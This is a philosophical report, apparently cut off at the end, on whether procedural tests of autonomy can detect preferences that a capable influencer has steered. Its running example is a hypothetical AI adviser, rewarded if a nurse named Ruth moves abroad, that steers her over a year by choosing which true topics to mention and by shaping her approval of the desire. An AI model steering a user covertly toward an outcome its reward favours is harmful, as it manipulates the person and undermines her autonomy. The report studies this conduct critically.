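# How a capable influencer could pass procedural tests of authentic preference

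## What makes a preference count as a person's own

Personal autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself, which means acting on desires and values that are in some sense one's own rather than imposed by somebody else. It is hard to say what makes a preference one's own, and since the 1970s the leading answers have been procedural. They hold that a preference belongs to a person if she formed it, or endorses it, in the right way, whatever it is a preference for. A desire to enter a convent and a desire to race motorcycles can therefore both count as a person's own.

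These views face a difficulty when someone else helps form a preference. An influencer is any person, institution or AI system that affects what someone comes to want or believe. Everyone grows up with influencers, such as parents and teachers. Steering is influence that makes a particular outcome more likely because the influencer aims at that outcome or is optimised for it. A very capable influencer might steer a person's desire, her approval of that desire, and the reasons she encounters for and against it. It is not obvious that a procedural test could then distinguish the resulting preference from one she reached by herself.

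### Why ownership matters

When a preference is a person's own, other people have some reason to help her satisfy it, or at least not to interfere, even if they think it unwise. This claim on others is the preference's authority. Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, argues that a state owes its citizens help in getting what they autonomously prefer, unless stronger considerations weigh against it, because such help is part of respecting them as persons. In his view, the features that make a preference autonomous also make it worthy of respect. The usual objection to paternalism, which is interfering with someone against her will for her own good, rests on the same idea. Such interference implies that she cannot decide for herself how best to pursue her good (*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

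Whether a preference is a person's own can affect whether others may act on her consent. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the Bristol philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines a visitor who admires an ornament and a host who offers it as a gift. Normally the visitor may take it, but not if he extracted the offer with a threat. Pettigrew then supposes that the host makes the offer freely, but does so because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself, until she became someone who always gives way. She means the offer, and on reflection she approves of her own selflessness. Pettigrew thinks it still seems wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than after a threat of violence, so a preference's authority can come in degrees.

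He also describes the host's preference as genuinely her own, and says the fault is in how she came to have it. Other philosophers would say that a preference formed that way is not fully hers. The two descriptions differ less than they appear to, because on both, the visitor has less reason to act on the offer than its sincerity would suggest.

A preference can still matter when it lacks full authority. If someone has planted a craving in me and it torments me, you have a reason to relieve it, but the reason is my distress, not my say-so. A defect in a preference also does not entitle other people to decide for the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even when we know a person is under heavy outside pressure, we may show her less respect by overriding her than by letting her make her own mistakes, as long as she can still weigh her options and choose.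 Overriding her might be justified despite that loss of respect.

A test of autonomy can be too demanding. According to Freyenhagen's *Autonomy's Substance*, the status of an autonomous person brings, among other things, the full set of individual liberal rights. A test that most ordinary adults failed would strip them of protections they plainly ought to have. Judging a single preference is different from judging a whole person. A smoker who cannot stop may govern the rest of her life perfectly well. Likewise, a person can have a desire that an influencer planted without losing the standing to run her affairs.

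Asking a person whether a preference is her own cannot settle the matter, even if she knows what she has decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) argues that anyone who acts must treat her own judgment about what to do as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should obey someone else. She keeps this authority as long as she acts, but she can have it without any real control, much as a president may keep the power to sign laws while the army dictates which ones get signed. A theory of autonomy has to explain when the forces that move a person leave her in charge and when they reduce her approval to a formality.

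### Desires about desires

Much of the vocabulary for discussing what makes a preference a person's own comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". According to Pomona College lecture notes on the paper, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only human beings form second-order ones.

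Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to be the one that moves a person to act. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving for the drug in order to understand it, without wanting the craving to move him to take any. Frankfurt called the second attitude, which the doctor lacks, a "second-order volition", and he held that these volitions are what make a creature a person.

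Frankfurt illustrates the distinction with three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to prevail, but the first one does. Frankfurt thought this man could sensibly say that the force moving him was not his own, even though the desire is in his own head. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he does not care which prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. He would have the craving whatever he thought of it, so on Frankfurt's account his will is not free. Yet he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

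The willing addict's craving comes from a chemical dependence, and he could not shake it off if he tried. For Frankfurt, the addict's approval of the craving is enough to make the act his own, and Frankfurt does not ask where that approval came from. In this report, "higher-order endorsement" covers both a person's approval of one of her desires and her wish to be moved by it.

### Kinds of test

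By Frankfurt's test, a preference is a person's own if she now endorses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such views "coherentist" because they require only that a motive fit with the mental state that represents the person's point of view. Philosophers disagree about which state that is. Frankfurt chose higher-order desires, Gary Watson chose judgments about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman added long-term plans. None of their tests depends on how the state arose or whether it is accurate. The willing addict is the standard example of someone who passes.

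A historical condition concerns how the preference came about. Gerald Dworkin's and John Christman's versions differ in detail, but a typical one requires that the person would not reject the preference's origin if she reflected on it. Pettigrew's essay gives an example of a history that looks bad but may be acceptable. Holt has never wanted children but, under pressure from a partner and a society that penalises the childless, gives in and has a child while still not wanting one. Months of close attention to the child then change how Holt sees the work of raising it, and play that once looked dull now looks like the forming of a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew counts the consent as fully effective, even though the process began with unjust pressure. He suggests that Holt's case differs from that of the host with the ornament in how much room each process left for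 making up one's own mind. The host's family left her almost none, whereas Holt was forced into contact with the child but not into a particular view of raising it.

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to change one's mind or conduct when the reasons change. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza are among the philosophers who base their accounts on it. The best-known example of someone who lacks it is Susan Wolf's character JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant who brings him up to admire cruelty. JoJo fully endorses his desires, so he would pass a test of present endorsement, but Wolf holds that his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong and that he is therefore not free. A milder version of the requirement, which doesn't refer to objective morality, requires only the ability to assess one's motives in the light of everything else one believes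 and wants, and to adjust them accordingly. A person who is badly wrong about the facts can still have that ability, but a pupil whose teachers had trained her not to question anything would lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her as governed by her "programmers".

Substantive conditions restrict what an autonomous person may want, value or believe about herself. The usual example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. She wears the clothes her husband likes, moves to whichever city suits his career, and counts her own interests as less important than his when she notices having any. She does this willingly and without inner conflict, so she would seem to pass a test of endorsement. Hill thinks the fault lies in her values, because she does not treat herself as a moral equal. Strong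 substantive views rule out preferences for subservience as such, while weak ones don't rule out any preferences directly but require certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect.

Finally, some philosophers think that inspecting a person's psychology can never be enough. A relational condition requires certain social relations, such as real power to refuse or leave. Marina Oshana's example is the feudal serf. He may be thoughtful and even content with his lot, but the lord of the manor controls his everyday affairs, and Oshana concludes that he lacks autonomy. She holds that power over one's own affairs is part of what autonomy is, so the serf would lack autonomy even if his powers of reflection were flawless. A proceduralist can accept the weaker and more familiar claim that bad company or an oppressive upbringing can damage a person's powers of reflection.

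*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes "structural" views such as Frankfurt's from "procedural" ones such as Christman's, while Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, groups the two together as "formal". This report uses "procedural" in a wide sense that covers both, for any test of how a preference arose or how its owner endorses it, rather than of its content. Reasons-responsiveness is harder to classify. Knutzen contrasts views that require a capacity to respond to norms with formal views, arguing that such a requirement constrains what a person can autonomously prefer. But Paul Benson, who defended a view of this kind, observed that someone competent to recognise a standard may still choose what is wrong by that standard. If he is right, responsiveness rules out no preference in advance and can count as a procedural condition.

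### Content neutrality

A theory of autonomy is content-neutral if it never rules out a preference because of what the preference is for. Theories that require present endorsement and theories that require an acceptable history are both content-neutral.

Liberals have a political reason to want a definition of autonomy that is neutral between ways of life. Citizens of a free society disagree permanently about religion, morality and what makes a life good, and liberals hope to justify the use of state power without taking sides. Many of them base that justification on respect for autonomous persons. If the definition of an autonomous person favoured some ways of life, the justification would not be neutral, because people who lived in other ways would not count as autonomous and their choices would not command the same respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders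 of the procedural conception adopt it because they see no other way to stay neutral between the values that reasonable adults come to hold.

A second reason for neutrality is to limit others' power over individuals. Many philosophers want a theory of autonomy to separate self-rule from right-rule, so that a person can govern herself badly and still be autonomous. Without that separation, anyone who thought a choice mistaken could call it non-autonomous and interfere. Several feminist philosophers have found neutrality attractive for similar reasons. Older ideals of autonomy celebrated the self-made man and made a life of care and dependence look like a failure of selfhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on a neutral account, a preference for such a life can be as autonomous as one for self-reliance.

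Freyenhagen doubts that liberals should seek neutrality. He argues that what matters, at least in a liberal society, is whether reasonable people could accept the values that an account of autonomy implies. Still, the appeal of neutrality explains why so many philosophers would prefer to address manipulation by refining the procedural conditions. If such a condition could exclude preferences produced by a capable influencer, nobody would need to pass judgment on what people want.

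### The case of Ruth

Ruth is a nurse who must choose between staying near her family and taking a post abroad. Every day for a year she talks with an AI adviser that earns a reward if she goes. The reward is a score, and training adjusts the adviser towards whatever raises it. Ruth goes. She is glad she did, approves of her wish to go, and can defend it to anyone who asks. The adviser still steered her if the conversations made her more likely to go because the reward favoured her going.

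She easily passes the test of present endorsement and, unlike the willing addict, isn't driven by a craving. She also seems to accept how her preference formed, since she took part in every conversation and has no complaint about them as she remembers them. She might not say the same if she were fully aware of the adviser's reward, and how much that matters depends on how the condition is worded. She also appears to be responsive to reasons. She can give reasons for and against taking the post, and we may suppose that she would have stayed at home if her mother had fallen seriously ill.

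Ruth does not obviously fail the remaining tests either. Wanting to nurse in another country is not servile, and nothing in the story suggests that she thinks little of herself. She had a job, could have turned the post down, and can resign from it and come back. A relational theorist might still want to know how much she had come to depend on the adviser by the end of the year, which we cannot tell from her position at work and at home. Pettigrew's discussion does not settle her case, because he considers only preferences formed under unjust social pressure, and nobody put Ruth under such pressure. But if she passes, as she seems to, her wish to live abroad has full authority, and her family owe it the same respect as if she had never spoken to the adviser.

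## The argument that a capable influencer can pass every procedural test

The reasoning about Ruth applies to other people and other tests. In numbered steps, it runs as follows.

1. Whether a preference passes a procedural test depends only on facts about the person's psychology and about how that psychology developed.
2. A capable enough influencer can bring those facts about, or can predict them and plan around them.
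3. It can do so while also making it very likely that the person ends up with the preference it aims at.
4. Therefore a preference can pass a procedural test even though an influencer steered the person towards it.

Premise 1 is plainly true of tests of present endorsement. Historical conditions are less simple, because an influencer's goal is, in a loose sense, part of a preference's history. A theorist could add the condition that nobody aimed at the result, but the test would then depend on the influencer as well as the person. The usual historical conditions concern only what the person went through and how she would react to it. Some of them bring in the influencer's goal indirectly, because they depend on whether she would object if she knew everything about the process. To pass such a test, the influencer would also have to make sure that the person would not object.

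Premises 2 and 3 can both be true, even though they may seem to conflict. A person who passes a test that requires an open mind might change her mind at any time, which should make it harder to control what she ends up thinking. Garnett explains in *Freedom and Indoctrination* how a manipulator could still do it. Ordinary indoctrinators have to make people's attitudes rigid because they cannot foresee how a flexible mind will develop. A manipulator who is extremely good at prediction can leave a person's attitudes open to revision, since she already knows how the person will revise them.

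### What makes an influencer capable

In this argument, an influencer is capable if it can predict how a person will respond, has many permissible messages to choose from, and gets repeated feedback.

The influencer's predictions don't have to be perfect. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that manipulation arguments in the free will debate fail because no manipulator could perfectly predict what someone will do, even in a deterministic universe. But De Marco and Cyr point out in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that the victims in these cases still seem to lack responsibility when a small element of chance is added. Steering someone requires even less accuracy, since it only has to make an outcome more likely.

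An influencer with many permissible messages to choose from can avoid anything that a procedural test would count against it. Ruth's adviser doesn't need to lie to or threaten her. On any evening it could bring up dozens of true and relevant things, such as the pay abroad, a former colleague who went and loved it, or her mother's health. A good friend might mention any of them. The adviser influences Ruth by choosing which to mention.

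Feedback can make up for weak prediction. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe a manipulator as "online" if he keeps watching someone after he first intervenes, is ready to intervene again if she strays, and could fairly reliably bring her back. A manipulator who knew enough at the start could instead build the corrections into the plan, which would still work if he died straight afterwards. Ruth's adviser is online in this sense, because it can adjust each day to how she reacted to the previous conversation.

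Small effects may be enough if they accumulate. Suppose Ruth is at first as likely to stay as to go, and each day's choice of topic multiplies the odds of her going by 1.01. After 365 days the odds are about 38 to 1, or a probability of about 97 per cent. Real effects would fade and sometimes backfire, so this is only an illustration. But when the change is spread over so many small effects, neither Ruth nor anyone else could identify a single conversation that changed her mind.

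### Three different conclusions

It is easy to confuse three things that one might conclude about Ruth.

One possibility is that Ruth only seems to pass the test. Perhaps she has learnt to recite reasons that do not move her, or perhaps she would be appalled to learn about the adviser's reward, and the test covers that reaction. If so, the test may be sound and somebody has applied it carelessly. Examining Ruth more closely would correct the mistake.

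Another possibility is that Ruth really does pass the tests, even though the adviser steered her. The numbered argument supports this possibility. Looking more closely at Ruth would not help, because she has everything the tests require.

The last claim is that passing the tests is not enough to give Ruth's preference full authority. This doesn't follow from the numbered argument, because none of its premises is about authority. It also needs the premise that this kind of steering weakens the claim a preference has on other people. A proceduralist can therefore accept the whole argument and still hold that Ruth's wish to live abroad deserves as much respect as anyone else's.

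The added premise can be fairly modest. De Marco and Cyr report that, in the free will debate, Patrick Todd observed that critics were trying to prove more than they needed to by arguing that manipulated people deserve no blame at all. He thought it would be enough to show that such people deserve less blame. Similarly, if steering lowers the authority of a preference even somewhat, passing the test does not guarantee full authority.

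### Earlier versions in the free will debate

The argument comes from an older one about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people could act freely and responsibly even if determinism were true. Many explain freedom by conditions that also appear in procedural theories of autonomy, such as endorsing one's desires and responding to reasons. Their critics try to describe someone who meets all these conditions but still seems to be controlled by another person.

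In 1996 Robert Kane distinguished forcing people to act against their will from manipulating them so that they do what we want while feeling that they have made up their own minds. He called such manipulation "covert nonconstraining control". His example is the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. Its members can do whatever they choose, but their upbringing has conditioned them to choose only what they can have. The compatibilist McKenna (2014) quotes this example at length in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*. The members are wholehearted about their desires, so they have all the freedom that Frankfurt's account requires. Kane thinks that their wills are still not their own, because their conditioners created their purposes. In *Dimensions of Responsibility*, Kane (2019) separated responsibility for expressing one's will in action from responsibility for having that will.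 The members of Skinner's community seem to have only the first.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that brainwashing threatens autonomy but disagree about why. Alfred Mele's thought experiment about two killers has led many of them to think that the answer lies in a person's history. Chuck enjoys killing people. As a boy he tortured animals with mixed feelings, then freely set out to get rid of his qualms and succeeded. Sweet Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until last night, when a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept, leaving her memory intact. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George, reflects on it, finds that it fits everything she now values, and kills him that afternoon.

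Chuck and Sally now have similar values and powers of reasoning, and they do equally well on a test of present endorsement. Yet many people judge Chuck, but not Sally, responsible for killing. A historical condition can explain the difference, because the psychologists changed Sally's values without engaging her capacity to assess them, which philosophers call bypassing.

Derk Pereboom's argument takes on several tests at once. His character Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the conditions of four compatibilist theories together. Plum acts in character and under no irresistible desire, he endorses the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons in a stable and sane pattern, and he can regulate his behaviour in the light of moral reasons. Pereboom then tells the story in four ways:

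- **Case 1:** neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning by remote technology while he deliberates.
- **Case 2:** neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they cannot control him directly.
- **Case 3:** Plum's home and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it.
- **Case 4:** Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe.

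Pereboom argues that no case differs from its neighbour in a way that matters to responsibility. If Plum is not responsible in case 1, then he is not responsible in case 4 either, and compatibilism is false.

Several critics have replied that the scientists in case 1 bypass Plum's agency altogether. This reply works less well against Mele's story of Diana and Ernie. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She assembles a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into Ernie, a man of ideal self-control. Thirty years later Ernie will deliberate rationally, judge it best to do the thing that brings about the event, and do it. Diana never tampers with Ernie's values, because he has none when she acts. He therefore satisfies even a condition that forbids bypassing a person's agency. De Marco and Cyr compare him with Bernie, who is exactly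 like him except that his egg formed in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, but nothing in the two men's minds or upbringing could explain the difference.

The argument about procedural tests requires only that people like Plum and Ernie can pass them. It does not depend on the further claim that manipulated people are no different from ordinary people in a deterministic universe, which Pereboom needs to refute compatibilism. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore still believe that the preferences of ordinary people have full authority, whether or not determinism is true.

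### Two principles that do not assume determinism

Diana can be certain of success because her universe is deterministic. Garnett argues that the problem remains even if ours is not, and derives it from two principles about free action. He uses "motivational elements" to cover preferences, desires, values and patterns of response to reasons.

- **No Radical Choice:** an action can be free, and a sound basis for praise or blame, only if some motivational element influenced it. The influence may be merely probabilistic.
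- **Strong Influence:** an action can be free, and a sound basis for praise or blame, even if motivational elements influenced it very significantly.

By No Radical Choice, each free choice draws on motives the person already has. If she chose those motives, she chose them on the basis of earlier ones. Nobody has made infinitely many choices, so her first choice must have drawn on motives she did not choose. A manipulator could have supplied them. By Strong Influence, those motives could make an action very likely without making it unfree. So it seems an action can be free even if a skilled and sinister manipulator engineered it.

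Neither principle is easy to give up. Anyone who rejects No Radical Choice has to accept that a choice can be free even if it has no connection with anything the person cares about. Rejecting Strong Influence means accepting that someone whose duty, interests and inclinations all overwhelmingly favour the same course may be unfree because of it. Garnett therefore thinks that the problem also affects many libertarians, meaning philosophers who believe in free will and reject determinism. He imagines Diana in an undetermined world, where she can only make it highly probable that Ernie will do as she wants. If Ernie then does it, many people will still hesitate to call him fully free.

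The derivation has a gap. The two principles allow that a person may be free when motives she did not choose strongly influence her, but they don't establish that she may be free when someone else chose those motives to get her to act. That follows only if the source of the motives makes no difference to her freedom. Frankfurt accepts that it makes no difference, so he cannot use the gap to reject the conclusion. Garnett can, because he thinks that one kind of freedom is not being subject to another's will, and on this view Ernie has less freedom than he would have had without Diana.

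Strong Influence is the more relevant principle in Ruth's case because her adviser did not supply her first motives. It takes her values as they are and affects what she hears about. Given those values, a year of well-chosen topics may make her very likely to go. If a procedural theorist calls that likelihood a defect in itself, they must find the same defect whenever good reasons make someone very likely to act.

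Garnett doubts that ordinary manipulators could do what Diana does. He thinks that in our world the only way to control another person over the long term is probably to make their attitudes rigid. But he is discussing teachers who shape what their pupils will do decades later, when the teachers can no longer correct anything. An influencer who wants a single decision within a year, and who stays in touch throughout, has an easier task. We cannot learn from thought experiments how far an actual influencer could succeed at this task while leaving the person's mind open.

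### The hard-line reply

McKenna introduced the terms "soft-line" and "hard-line" for two kinds of reply to manipulation cases. A soft-line reply finds a relevant difference between the manipulated person and an ordinary one. A hard-line reply resists the judgment that the manipulated person is unfree and not responsible. McKenna advises compatibilists to lean towards the hard line because, he argues, the critic can usually rewrite the story so that the victim meets whatever extra condition a soft-liner proposes. His argument supports premise 2, even though he opposes Pereboom's argument.

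McKenna answers Pereboom by taking the four cases in reverse. Plum in case 4 is an ordinary man with a full emotional life, capable of remorse and pride. Readers who are undecided about determinism should leave it open whether he is responsible. If no two neighbouring cases differ in any relevant way, they should leave it open in case 1 as well. McKenna claims only that the manipulated Plum is not clearly unfree. Pereboom responds that undecided readers should let clearer cases guide them on unclear ones, and that our intuitions about case 1 are clearer than those about case 4.

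McKenna grants that case 1 carries some weight against him, but he thinks other examples help to balance it. People come out of religious conversions, the birth of a child or a violent childhood with values they never chose, and we usually still treat them as responsible. He describes Ann, who in early childhood lived through a parent's slow death under primitive chemotherapy and grew up believing that life should not be squandered. She regards this history as a source of her autonomy. Her case is good evidence that a person can own values she did not choose, but weaker evidence about steering because, as McKenna acknowledges, nobody arranged her experiences to shape her.

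Frankfurt took a harder line than McKenna. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) quotes a passage in which he allows that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and says that the person would then be responsible for the conduct it led to. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it is "irrelevant" whether those circumstances are natural forces or somebody's design. He also held that how autonomously a person chooses does not depend on where the conditions that led to the choice came from. If authority follows autonomy, Frankfurt is rejecting the premise that steering reduces authority.

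Frankfurt and McKenna can both accept that the manipulated person passes the tests. McKenna's reply, unlike Frankfurt's, concerns only responsibility and the freedom it requires, so it leaves the question of authority open. *The relationship between autonomous and morally responsible agency* argues that, on one reasonable account of autonomy, neither autonomous agency nor responsible agency requires the other. John Martin Fischer thinks our intuitions about manipulated people are really about their autonomy, which he says responsibility does not require. Garnett recommends replying that Ernie may be a fair target for praise and blame without being a model of free agency.

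Cyr's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* adapts a milder story from Mele, which helps to separate the two questions. Beth is a student with many interests. Her professor fails to talk her out of them, then has neuroscientists secretly alter her so that she cares more about her work. She weighs a planned camping trip against a chance to study, decides to study, and offends her friends. Cyr asks whether the friends may blame her. A separate question is whether the professor can defend himself by saying that he is only helping Beth to get what she wants. Her new preference seems a poor basis for that defence, even if she is responsible for skipping the trip.

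Beth's case makes it plausible that steering can reduce authority, but the interference in her case was crude and bypassed her judgment. Ernie's case is less clear. Garnett describes freedom from other people's wills as part of a flourishing life and says it is not directly a basis for rights. Someone could agree that Ernie's life lacks something valuable and still think others owe his preferences full respect.

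### The objection from upbringing

Frankfurt's remark about circumstances points to a more general objection. Parents and teachers deliberately shape children's values long before the children can assess those values. If such influence took away a preference's authority, hardly any adult would have preferences with authority.

Cyr makes the objection precise by considering the first time a person acts freely. She must then act from a character she did not control, since any earlier control would have required earlier freedom. So lack of control over one's character cannot rule out freedom, and a manipulated person may be free too. Cyr illustrates this with a short story by Greg Egan. Its narrator, Mark, has a brain implant based on the neural records of four thousand dead men. He can adjust his tastes, but he worries that he did not really choose the woman he loves. He eventually decides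 that everyone has to make a life out of an inheritance they did not choose. One might object that Mark, unlike the victims of covert manipulation, knows where his tastes came from. Cyr answers that ordinary people cannot trace the exact origins of their motives either.

Cyr concedes that manipulation can make a person less free, because freedom is a form of control, and someone whose character others have just replaced has had less control over it than an adult who has spent years revising hers. This applies much more to Sally than to Ruth. Nobody replaced Ruth's values overnight, and she spent the year thinking about her own life, so by Cyr's measure she may have lost very little freedom.

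The objection succeeds against any view on which a preference has authority only if nobody else shaped it. But some ways of shaping people leave them more independent than others. Garnett compares two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High instils fixed doctrines that its pupils never question. Enlightened College teaches everything as provisional and trains its pupils to criticise what they are taught. The College's teachers also influence their pupils greatly, but they want them to believe whatever turns out to be true, and they cannot reliably predict what the pupils will conclude. Garnett argues that the College's graduates are therefore much less subject to their teachers' wills.

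A capable influencer could teach the way the College does and still have as much control as Indoctrination High. Its pupils would have open minds and good critical skills, but it would know in advance what they would conclude. They would pass every procedural test that the College's ordinary graduates pass. If ordinary education leaves people's preferences with full authority, part of the reason may be that teachers don't know enough to determine what their pupils will think as adults.

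A proceduralist could answer that the teacher's greater knowledge does not make the pupils worse off, since they reason just as well. This seems right if the teacher merely foresees what they will conclude. It is less convincing if the teacher chose the lessons to produce that conclusion, because a teacher with a different aim could have led the same pupils to a different one through equally good reasoning.

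## Shaping a desire together with its endorsement

Frankfurt's test compares a person's desire with her own view of that desire. If an influencer changes only the desire, the person may disapprove of what she now wants, and the test will detect the conflict. An influencer who also changes the person's view of the desire leaves no conflict to detect. The main repairs to Frankfurt's test therefore add a requirement about where her approval came from.

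### Frankfurt and the source of approval

Frankfurt accepted in 1971 that someone else might be responsible for a person having the will she wants. He imagined a willing addict whose addiction another person had deliberately caused, and allowed that both might be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compared them to two people who press separate switches for the same light at the same moment.

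In that example the other person produced the craving, and Frankfurt did not say who produced the approval. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, notes the worry that a manipulator might create both, and reports Lippke's argument that advertising already does something similar. Advertisements make people want a particular drink, but together they also promote a consumer's way of life. Someone who steps back to assess her desire for the drink may then use values she got from advertising. Ruth's adviser could also shape both the desire and the approval. It might spend the first months on stories that lead her to admire adventurous people, and only then turn to the post abroad, so that when she comes to want the post, she also approves of wanting it.

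Roger Crisp proposed a defence that stays within Frankfurt's framework. As Aylsworth reports it, most people have a higher-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge, so any desire that comes from covert manipulation conflicts with that higher-order desire. But Ruth cannot notice the conflict, because she doesn't know about the reward. The defence also works only for people who have and keep the desire not to be covertly manipulated, and an influencer that can change Ruth's other higher-order desires could weaken this one too.

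A related difficulty is that a second-order desire is only another desire. Watson asked why it should have special authority, since a person might be as careless about her higher-order desires as the wanton addict is about his cravings. If a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to give it authority, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment to a desire settles the matter at every higher level at once. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's complaint that this answer is unhelpful if making such a commitment just means refusing to go any higher.

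Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, traces Frankfurt's two later answers to the regress. In the first, Frankfurt compares a person who endorses a desire with someone checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but at some point she accepts the answer without reservation because she believes further accurate checks would only confirm it. She has no remaining doubt, so stopping there is not arbitrary. In the same way, a decision to accept a desire without reservation makes it her own. Rostbøll says that Frankfurt later replaced decision with satisfaction because people can make decisions they do not identify with. On this second answer, a person is wholehearted about a desire if her higher-order attitudes do not conflict and she has no interest in changing them. Her lack of interest must come from understanding and evaluating her own condition, but she does not have to form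 any further attitude, so the regress never starts.

Wholeheartedness may stop the regress, but it doesn't rule out steering. Ruth was torn at the beginning of the year and settled by the end, as she would be if the adviser had steered her successfully. Her lack of doubt also proves little, as the comparison with arithmetic shows. A pupil who has learnt a wrong rule for carrying digits can check her sum ten times and get the same wrong answer. Other people can correct her, because the right answer doesn't depend on her rule. If the adviser has influenced the values Ruth uses to check her desire, repeated checking will confirm the desire, and on Frankfurt's account there is no independent answer to compare it with.

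Rostbøll objects that satisfaction may simply happen to a person, which makes her look rather like the wanton. To know whether she is free, we also need to know how she came to be satisfied. He borrows five requirements from Richard Double:

- **Self-knowledge:** she has true beliefs about her own mental states.
- **Reasonability:** she is motivated to assess her beliefs, desires and choices critically.
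- **Intelligence:** she is good at acquiring and using knowledge about herself and the world.
- **Efficacy:** she has the power to control her mental states, including her choices.
- **Unity:** one and the same agent meets the other four requirements.

These conditions improve on Frankfurt's treatment of the willing addict, who may have unconsciously adjusted his approval to fit a craving he could not resist. But they do little to rule out what Ruth's adviser did, because Ruth knows what she wants, thinks about it critically, and could still change her mind. She even meets a stricter condition that Rostbøll finds in Frankfurt's 1971 paper, that a person with free will could have acted on a different desire. The willing addict could not have, but Ruth would have stayed at home if her mother had fallen ill. The conditions therefore exclude approval that rests on compulsion or self-deception,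 but not approval that someone else has cultivated in a clear-headed person.

### Dworkin and procedural independence

In "Autonomy and Behavior Control" (1976), Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as requiring both authenticity, meaning that a person identifies with her motives, and procedural independence, which concerns the source of that identification. Her identification lacks procedural independence if other people have influenced it in ways that make it not really hers. His examples include hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence.

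This condition rightly covers how the approval arose as well as the desire. But because it uses the term "manipulation", we must already know whether the adviser manipulated Ruth to find out whether her approval is independent. If "manipulation" means influence that undermines autonomy, the definition is circular. If it means something else, such as influence with a certain aim or method, the condition is only as good as that definition. Hyun (1999) faces the same difficulty in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*. Hyun argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination may have produced them, and then defines authentic values as ones whose causal history is free of coercion and manipulation.

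Dworkin also described procedural independence more generally, in a way that avoids the circularity. He said it requires us to distinguish influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from influences that improve them. We could in principle examine Ruth's faculties before and after the year without first deciding whether anyone had manipulated her. The adviser would probably pass this test, because after a year of discussing a hard choice every day, Ruth may be better at imagining consequences and noticing her own assumptions.

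The best repair is to apply Dworkin's distinction to the particular decision, because an influence can improve someone's general ability to reflect while making her less able to decide one question well. Suppose there are forty true and relevant considerations, twenty on each side, and the adviser raises fifteen in favour of going and five against. Ruth may reason superbly about the twenty she hears and still have an unbalanced view of the choice. But using this as a test requires a standard for a fair selection, which Dworkin's condition doesn't provide.

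A list of forbidden methods can also exclude too much. Aylsworth describes Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist. She doesn't mind how he does it, and he succeeds by using an unconscious fear. Hypnotic suggestion is on Dworkin's list, yet Samantha chose the treatment and is glad of the result. Her case suggests that a preference's authenticity depends on whether the person accepts the process that produced it, which is the idea behind Christman's theory.

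### Christman's first test

Christman set out three conditions in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development while paying attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance did not, or would not, depend on factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
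3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Aylsworth uses these conditions to distinguish two readers of online news. Maya's social media sites play on her unconscious fears to keep her watching, and she ends up buying things she does not need. Ricardo tells his news site that he wants to read a wide range of views, but he keeps returning to a few partisan outlets. The site then shows him advertisements that subtly suggest wide reading would make him more attractive. He starts to read more widely and believes that he simply enjoys the articles. Both sites influence their readers through unconscious motives. Maya would have resisted if she had understood this, but Ricardo might not have minded, because the site was helping him do what he had said he wanted. Aylsworth thinks most manipulative advertising would still fail the test, since few people would accept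 an advertiser's profit as a good reason for changing their desires.

The adviser's reward resembles a profit motive, so Ruth's preference might fail for the same reason, but that depends on what counts as paying attention to the process. Ruth took part in every conversation and did not resist. If that is enough, she passes the first half of the first condition, and because the two halves are joined by "or", it doesn't matter what she would have thought of the reward. This reading seems too generous, since someone can watch a conjuror's hands without learning how the trick works. On a better reading, paying attention to the process includes knowing what the adviser was trying to bring about. Ruth might well have resisted if she had known that, so the test can exclude a crude version of the adviser.

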